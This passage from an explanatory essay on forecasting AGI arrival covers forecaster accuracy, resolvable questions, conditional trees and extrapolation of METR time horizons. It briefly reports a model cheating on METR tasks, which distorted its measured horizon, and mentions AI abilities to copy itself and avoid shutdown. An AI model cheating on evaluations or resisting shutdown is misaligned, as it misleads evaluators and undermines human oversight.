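They later found that they had been too cautious. At the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers was late 2029. In April, he and his colleagues moved it to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and by August it was November 2027. Then METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times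 as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

### Skill or luck in a fast period

The forecasters who look best in late 2026 are mostly those who expected fast progress, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, mainly because of models trained to reason at length before answering. Suppose one forecaster expects every score to rise by 30 points a year and another expects 10. In a fast year, the first forecaster will be right about every score, but only because of one correct guess about the general speed of progress.

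When AI progress was slower, forecasters who had predicted rapid advances were less accurate. Simon and Minsky are the famous examples. Sarma and colleagues note that early optimism came mostly from a few prominent people, while others, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more cautious. The cautious researchers would have ranked first for accuracy in 1985.

How accurate the leaders of AI companies appear can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Todd rates them as only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expect within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned website that records prominent predictions by company leaders and others. By September it had settled five and counted one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include predictions that AI would write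 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The two assessments are also compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd treats it as a small error.

Forecasters would show skill by making accurate predictions that don't all depend on the general speed of progress, such as which test scores will rise fastest or where progress will stall. There is little evidence that the bold forecasters have this skill. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench and slower revenue growth than occurred. The AI Digest group made the same two errors, although its members were otherwise close on most tests. Todd says he corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, which is encouraging, but this covers less than a year in which the faster trend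 continued.

The AI Digest survey offers the most direct comparison, because people with early and late dates answered the same questions. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher test scores. On the tests related to AI research, their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people who expected HLMI later (higher is better). Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so neither group was detectably better at forecasting the year ahead in 2025.

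## Splitting the question into parts that can be settled

Forecasters of AI have done best on questions with a near deadline and a published answer, such as next year's score on a test. The question "When will AGI arrive?" has neither. A forecaster can replace it with smaller questions that a stranger could judge, and write down in advance how much each answer would change her estimate of the arrival date. Such questions are harder to write than they seem, and some of the best-known AGI questions contain parts that nobody can now check.

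### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear enough to settle by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but cannot read the questioner's mind. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will it be hot in Boston on Friday?" fails because he would have to ask what counts as hot. It would pass if reworded as "Will the thermometer at Boston's airport read above 30°C at noon on Friday?"

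The clairvoyant could not answer "Will AGI arrive in 2027?" without knowing whether a system in a laboratory counts, whether it has to control a robot and how many kinds of work it must do. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, included the prediction "AGI 2027" without a definition. Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His rule that every condition in a prediction must hold, not just the easiest, is a good one, but it can't be applied to a prediction that states no conditions.

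The dispute that the sceptic predicts has already begun. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had himself helped write a definition of AGI, but Forrester complains that he switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

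A question that passes the clairvoyant test may still be impossible for real judges to settle, because they know less than a clairvoyant. For example, only a clairvoyant could say whether any computer in the world holds a program able to do every desk job. A usable question therefore also needs a deadline, a public source and a rule for what happens if the source disappears.

If a test will settle the question, the question should also specify the test setup. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on this test. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. These results would leave a bet on "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of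 2026" in dispute unless the bet specified the software.

### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Anthony's question about "weakly general" AI and Barnett's about "general" AI both replace the word AGI with four feats that a single system must be able to perform:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test good enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it |
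| Knowledge and language | Scores 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Averages 90% on MMLU |
| Problem-solving | Beats 75% of students on the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solves interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

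(In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.)

These criteria are far better than an undefined "AGI", but parts of them are outdated. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, was last held in 2019. No one ever won its silver prize, so a judge today has to imagine what would have won it. An early copy of Anthony's text, labelled as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), also requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. That made sense in January 2020, but companies now train models on a large share of the public internet and rarely publish the contents. Outsiders therefore can't check the condition, and the strongest models probably violate it.

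A system could also meet the criteria without settling the question, because someone has to demonstrate the feats or the developers have to state credibly that their system can perform them. A company whose model proves theorems has little reason to spend a week testing it on a 1984 video game. The forecasts therefore depend both on when AI will be able to do all this and on when someone will demonstrate it. This could explain why the median stayed two years away between late 2024 and mid-2026 more simply than a theory about how forecasters reason.

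Both questions were still open in autumn 2026. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 on Anthony's question about weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 on Barnett's question about general AI. A question with four parts settles only when the last part is met. For general AI, that will probably be assembling the model car. 80,000 Hours calls the definition too strict because of this task, since an AI could do most remote jobs without being able to assemble anything. It also calls the definition too loose, because none of the tasks involves long projects or new scientific ideas.

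On a third Metaculus question, the median forecast is 28 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters do not strictly add up, but the site's users seem, oddly, to expect superintelligence at about the same time as a robot that can build a model car, which the general AI question requires.

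Despite their faults, the written criteria make it possible to show that some forecasters really disagree. At the end of October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used criteria of intermediate difficulty, with the video game in place of the model car. (80,000 Hours lists the tournament's definition as the same as Barnett's, but it was easier.) If only the definitions differed, the tournament's superforecasters should have given a year between 2028 and 2040. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave 2060, at least 20 years later than the wording could explain.

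### One judge or a panel

The tournament also tried a shortcut, which was to make one person the judge. Forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists:

| By | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

A clairvoyant could answer this question by searching everything that Bostrom will ever say. But the forecasts depend on Bostrom's standards and his willingness to speak as well as on AI. The date 2100 also requires a rule for who would replace Bostrom, since he was born in 1973 and would be 127. Only five AI experts answered, so one unusual opinion could change their figures a lot.

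Forecasters gave very different answers when the tournament's organisers later defined AGI by its effects. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly. Linear interpolation between the Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. Part of the gap may be because more superforecasters answered the follow-up (78, compared with about 30). They may also expect Bostrom to recognise AGI long before it can do everyone's job. But answers conflicted even within the follow-up, where 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years and only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Like the surveyed researchers, many of them probably had no settled forecast.

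The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the LEAP panellists agree that it exists, under the definition based on beating strong professionals at desk work. A vote has advantages over a test because panellists can consider things that no benchmark covers, a company can't train a model to pass a vote, and no single person's quirks decide the outcome.

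The clairvoyant would still need to know who counts as a panellist. LEAP surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. If every vote counts equally, the public decides, and it has so far expected slower progress than the experts. Membership also matters over time, because the institute planned to run LEAP until 2028 and the median date for AGI is 2050. The panellists also have a stake in the result because they would be voting on their own forecasts. An organiser could solve most of these problems by naming separate jurors and specifying how to replace them.

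### Vote shares reported as probabilities

LEAP's first survey in 2025 also relied on a future vote. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress rather than an expected 23% share of the vote.

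Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate polling at 55% may have a chance of winning nearer 90%. Two panellists could both write 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so see no chance of a majority for it. The other might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Someone who saw a 51% chance of such dramatic changes might write either 51%, which is the average share, or 100%, which is the most likely share.

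A co-author of the report at first defended the wording. By early December the institute had corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute avoided the problem by asking panellists for the probability that more than half would agree.

The critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a day, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One critic thought this was close to AGI, while the author replied that some respondents thought it had already happened. Readers interpreted the scenario differently despite several paragraphs of description, which supports the sceptic's first premise. Short questions about single facts are less open to differing interpretations.

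### Chains of conditions

Once the parts are clear enough to judge, a forecaster has to connect them to the arrival date. The simplest way is to list conditions that must all hold. Suppose that AGI by 2035 requires companies to keep paying for much larger computing clusters, AI to become reliable at projects that take months, and the resulting AI to be affordable. If a forecaster gives each condition a 60% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

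But the conditions are probably not independent, so multiplying their individual 60% chances probably gives the wrong answer. Companies that can afford larger clusters are more likely to make AI reliable, and a reliable system attracts the money and engineers that make it cheaper. If the second condition has an 80% chance once the first holds, and the third has a 90% chance once the other two hold, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 43%. The forecaster can still give each condition a 60% chance on its own. Her 60% for reliability, for example, could be a weighted average of 80% with larger clusters and 30% without them (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%).

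A long chain of conditions also makes an event look unlikely. Ten conditions with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of 35%, so a writer who wants AGI to seem far away can list more conditions. For each condition, the forecaster should therefore ask whether AGI could arrive without it. If there is a 40% chance that larger clusters aren't built, and AGI would still have a 10% chance without them, that adds four percentage points and raises the estimate from 43% to 47%.

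A chain also helps two people find where they disagree. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests keeping the structure of another person's model but filling in your own probabilities. If the overall probability hardly changes, the two people agree about AGI more than they thought, and if it changes a lot, they can easily find the link responsible.

Splitting questions into parts seems to make forecasts slightly more accurate, at least for AI systems. When researchers had AI systems do this before answering, the systems' Brier score improved by 6%, from 0.141 to 0.132. The result is encouraging, but those questions had known answers, so it is little evidence that splitting helps with a chain of questions that ends in 2035.

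### Ladders of dated indicators

The question can be split into a ladder, which is a series of increasingly difficult achievements, each with a forecast date. LEAP's 2026 survey includes two such achievements. The median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

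Suppose the eight-hour rung is reached in spring 2027, one year after the survey rather than the four years that was the experts' median. One expert might reason that everything will now come three years early, which moves AGI from 2050 to 2047. Another might reason that progress is four times as fast as expected, so AGI will come six years after the survey rather than 24, in 2032. People could pick whichever date suits them after the event, so a forecaster who uses a ladder should say beforehand how she will move the higher rungs if a lower one comes early or late.

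Ladders also expose contradictory forecasts. If reaching a harder milestone requires passing an easier one, the harder one can't be more likely by the same date. An event also can't become less likely when its deadline moves later. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100.

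### Conditional trees and the value of a question

The most useful next question often depends on the last answer, but a chain of questions follows only one path. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts to build branching diagrams of forecasting questions, with a probability on every branch. Their case study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters, was about whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public series of questions from the study. Anyone can forecast four of the most informative earlier indicators, then estimate the probability of the final outcome twice for each indicator, once assuming it happens and once assuming it doesn't.

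A small tree for AGI by 2035 might begin with a belief of 40% and a question that is equally likely to come out yes or no. A yes would raise the belief to 60% and a no would lower it to 20%. After a yes, the forecaster might look at whether the technology is getting cheaper, and after a no, at whether some new method has appeared:

| First answer | Second answer | Chance of this path | AGI by 2035 |
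|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 12.5% | 50% |
| No | No | 37.5% | 10% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 40%, the same as the starting belief. If the total were different, at least one of the numbers would be wrong.

The same figures can be used to rank questions by how much uncertainty their answers are expected to remove. A belief of 40% has an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the same variance used in the test of belief movement. The answer to the first question moves the belief to 60% or 20%, where the uncertainty is 0.24 or 0.16, an average of 0.20. The first question is therefore expected to remove 0.04, or a sixth of the total. Adding the second layer lowers the expected uncertainty to 0.155, so the whole tree removes about a third.

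Candidate questions can differ enormously on this measure:

| Question | Chance of yes | Belief if yes | Belief if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and relevant | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.040 |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 5% | 90% | 37% | 0.013 |
| Balanced but barely relevant | 50% | 42% | 38% | 0.0004 |

The dramatic question is worth only a third as much as the balanced one because the answer will almost certainly be no, even though a yes would make headlines. Waiting to see whether AGI arrives by 2035 removes the full 0.24, but the answer then comes too late for planning. A forecaster therefore has to weigh how much she would learn from a question against how soon it will be settled.

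### What would change minds

A question may inform each forecaster but do little to settle a disagreement between them. Suppose Eve gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and Finn gives it 20%. If they agree on the probability of a short-run event, they should expect the gap to stay at 40 points on average, however each would update on it. To expect the gap to narrow, they need an event whose probability they disagree about. Say Eve gives the event a 75% chance and would move to 70% if it happened and 30% if it did not, while Finn gives it 25% and would move to 50% or 10%. The gap would then fall to 20 points whether or not the event happened.

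In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions about AI risk with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts, and the 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. They worked together for eight weeks, during which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

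One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about AI safety research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in practice. Both groups also thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds.

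For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told the final answer by an oracle. The institute illustrates this with two imaginary participants:

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief in catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of yes | 20% | 20% |
| Belief if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Belief if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of variance removed | 4.7% | 1.4% |
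| Share of entropy removed | 5.2% | 9.3% |

Entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), measures uncertainty under the logarithmic score, as variance does under the Brier score. The last two rows follow from the others, and only entropy reproduces the institute's range. Variance gives very little weight to the sceptic's jump from 1% to 3.37%, although the risk more than triples. Entropy is therefore the better way to rank questions about very unlikely events. The choice matters less for AGI by 2035, where the belief is near 40%. There, the balanced question above removes 17% of the variance and 13% of the entropy.

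The study was about catastrophe, so other questions may work better for arrival dates, and the participants' answers about dates suggest where to look for them. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Questions about how fast society changes once AI is capable might help resolve this disagreement, but questions about test scores will do little.

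### Settled proxies and an open question

The main objection to splitting the question is that every part can be settled while the original question stays open. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test named for AGI, yet people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Similarly, a system that met all of Metaculus's criteria might still be useless for a three-month project. Another problem is that once a test becomes a famous sign of AGI, companies train their models for it, which makes the score a worse guide to the models' other abilities.

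The objection is right about any proxy that a forecaster treats as a definition, but it is weaker against a proxy with conditional probabilities attached. If Ana writes that a certain score would raise her belief in AGI by 2035 from 48% to 51%, she has admitted in advance that the score is weak evidence, and nobody can later present it as a breakthrough for her view. She can also keep the original question in the set for a jury to settle, and use the proxies as early evidence.

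That reply has limits, because nobody can fully check the conditional probabilities. If the score arrives, we will eventually learn whether AGI followed, but never what would have happened if the score had not arrived. Half of Ana's conditional forecasts will go unscored, and each of the others concerns a single event. Splitting the question does not strengthen the weak part of the forecast, but it is still worth doing because it identifies that part and keeps it separate from the parts that can be scored.

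### A worked example

Take the question of whether AGI, as LEAP defines it, will exist by the end of 2035. Suppose that the 48% in Ana's table is for this definition. She might replace her single number with these six questions, which a stranger could settle from the sources named:

| | Question | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has an AI system reached a time horizon of 160 hours, a working month, at 80% reliability? | End of 2028 | METR's published measurements |
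| B | In a blind trial covering 20 desk occupations, did a system on sale beat 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in at least 15 of them? | End of 2030 | The trial's published results |
| C | Did the best system in that trial cost no more than five times as much as the professionals? | End of 2030 | The same trial |
| D | Did US workers use generative AI in at least 18% of their working hours in 2030? | End of 2031 | The survey series that LEAP uses |
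| E | Does the US have fewer white-collar jobs than at the end of 2026? | End of 2031 | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| F | Has a majority of a named jury agreed that AGI exists? | End of 2035 | The jury's recorded vote |

Questions A to C cover three parts of the definition, which are long tasks, breadth and cost. D and E concern effects that AGI would probably have but that weaker systems could also cause. LEAP's experts have already forecast both. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 18% of working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and 2% growth in white-collar jobs, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued.

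Ana then adds her probabilities, which are invented here:

| | Chance of yes | AGI by 2035 if yes | AGI by 2035 if no | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Month-long tasks | 60% | 64% | 24% | 15% |
| B. Twenty occupations | 40% | 78% | 28% | 24% |
| C. Cost | 70% | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| D. Working hours | 70% | 51% | 41% | 1% |
| E. White-collar jobs | 40% | 60% | 40% | 4% |

In every row, the two conditional figures average to 48% when weighted by the probability of each answer. The shares in the last column cannot be added together because the questions overlap, and a yes to A makes a yes to B more likely.

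B is the most informative question, but it is also the only one someone would have to pay for, since it needs hundreds of professionals to do and mark the work. A is nearly two-thirds as informative, settles two years earlier and costs Ana nothing. D is almost worthless for this purpose because people could use AI for a fifth of their working hours even if it couldn't do anyone's job. If she had to drop one question, it should be D, even though it is easy to measure.

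She would learn a good deal from A and B by the end of 2030. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that both come out yes, which would raise her forecast to 82%, and a one-in-three chance that both come out no, which would lower it to 17%. Anyone could score her 60% forecast for A at the start of 2029, nearly seven years before the jury's deadline.

F needs the most careful drafting. Ana could name 25 jurors with no published forecast of AGI, have them vote every December on the written definition, and let the remaining jurors fill any vacancy. She should also say now what she would conclude if A, B and C all resolved yes and the jury still voted no. Under LEAP's definition, that could happen if the trial left out the occupations hardest for AI. The jurors should then be able to name those occupations, and the next set of questions would be about them.

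## Turning a measured trend into a date

A forecaster can also get a date for AGI by measuring how fast AI is improving, choosing the level that would count as arrival and calculating when the trend will reach it. This method has the strongest evidence of skill, because researchers have tested trend extrapolation on decades of data about other technologies and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat simple trend rules. But nobody has tested the choice of level, or the assumption that a system at that level would transform the economy.

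### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and added random noise. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, their basic model is

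yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and nₜ is that year's surprise. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so surprises accumulate instead of cancelling out. To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average change over the last m years and extended it. The expected squared error of such a forecast, measured in units of the squared size of a typical yearly surprise, is

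(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future surprises. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope, an error that grows quickly with distance and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate the size of a typical surprise from only a few years. Taking square roots gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's surprise:

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 16 yearly changes on record |
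|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting later years of a historical record from earlier data alone. Using five yearly changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra number, the same for every technology, the predicted errors fitted well at nearly every distance. They chose the number to fit those errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence, but adjusting one number could hardly have produced a match at 20 different distances.

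Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes in the main test, so the trends were stable enough for old data to help. More than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. For comparison, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The test's main weakness is its choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, then hindcast only those that were. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. A forecaster in 1975 could not have known which technologies to leave out. The test therefore shows how well trends extrapolate for technologies that kept improving, but a forecaster of AI also has to predict whether AI will keep improving.

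### METR's time horizon

The closest thing AI has to a cost curve is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a standard form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

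p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p(t) is 80%. These hours measure the difficulty of the task for people, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces the values in METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. These imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty.

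The estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record since 2019, but every 129 days for models released after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November. The new suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The calculations below start from the May 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If that horizon has doubled every four months since then, it is now about ten hours, and starting from that figure would give the same dates.

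### From three hours to a working year

Suppose that AI could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) = 9.3.

At four months each, they take 37 months and end in June 2029. At seven months each, they take 65 months and end in October 2031. Other thresholds give other dates:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
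|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 5.7 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

The highest threshold is 125 times the lowest, but using the highest instead of the lowest delays the date by only 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the one-year date by the same 28 months. Because growth is exponential, even a huge error in the threshold changes the date fairly little, provided that some finite horizon is enough.

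Farmer and Lafond's results suggest how much error to add for the trend itself. The technologies that improved faster also deviated more from their trends, and for the fastest ones, a year's progress typically differed from the trend by roughly three-quarters of an average year's progress or more. If AI follows that pattern, a date forecast three years ahead from seven years of data would have a standard error of about 1.6 years, or two years if good years tend to follow good years. This is a rough guide, because none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as AI's time horizon has. METR's record up to 2025 was also unusually smooth, which would make the error smaller.

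### Errors in the starting value and the slope

The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The ends of that interval are about two doublings apart, which puts their arrival dates eight months apart on the fast trend. The suite has too few long tasks to measure the horizon precisely. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

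*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change the slope. The slope could change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

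*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's. But it estimates a 50% horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12 hours. The doubling time therefore seems more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

Cheating is harder to correct for. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress on the fast trend. Training can also distort the measure without any cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR publishes descriptions of many of the tasks, and that a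 company could train its models on similar ones.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this easier range during 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth in the time horizon probably came from measuring progress in human time. This does not explain why the horizon kept growing quickly after it passed 30 minutes.

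A small hindcast shows how the trend has done recently. In November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had estimated in August that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Three forecasts were therefore available for the best model five months later:

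| Rule | Forecast for April 2026 | Doublings below the measured 3.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49 minutes | 1.9 |
| Doubling every seven months | 80 minutes | 1.2 |
| Doubling every 135 days | 106 minutes | 0.8 |

Extending either trend gave a closer forecast than assuming no change, but only the faster trend's forecast falls inside METR's interval. Extending the most recent trend came closest, though one comparison is weak evidence, especially since Mythos Preview was an unusually large step.

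### Automated coders and curves that bend upwards

Forecasters used to extrapolate computing power instead. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime and all of evolution. She then projected when a developer could afford it, which gave a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040. Plenty of data supported the trends in hardware prices and spending, but her estimates of the computation needed differed by a factor of more than a trillion.

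The AI Futures Project's model keeps part of this structure. It projects effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and also simulates how AI speeds up research on those algorithms. Its main early milestone is the automated coder, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

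A central assumption is that horizons may grow faster than exponentially. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

The total never exceeds 40 months, no matter how large n gets. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon reaches a work-year in June 2028, ten work-years in October 2028 and infinity in September 2029.

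The accelerating curve removes most of the disagreement about the threshold, but it also makes the date depend less on the data. If the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, at 11 seconds, the work-year date would come 40 months later under ordinary exponential growth but only ten months later under the accelerating curve. The 2025 model used a rule of this form in many of its simulations, and critics objected that the assumed curve largely determined the date and that little evidence supported it.

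METR's data gave the critics some support, because an exponential fitted the record from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Greenblatt's figures show that doubling times have since shortened. This could be the start of an accelerating curve or a single change to a faster trend, and a few years of data are not enough to tell which.

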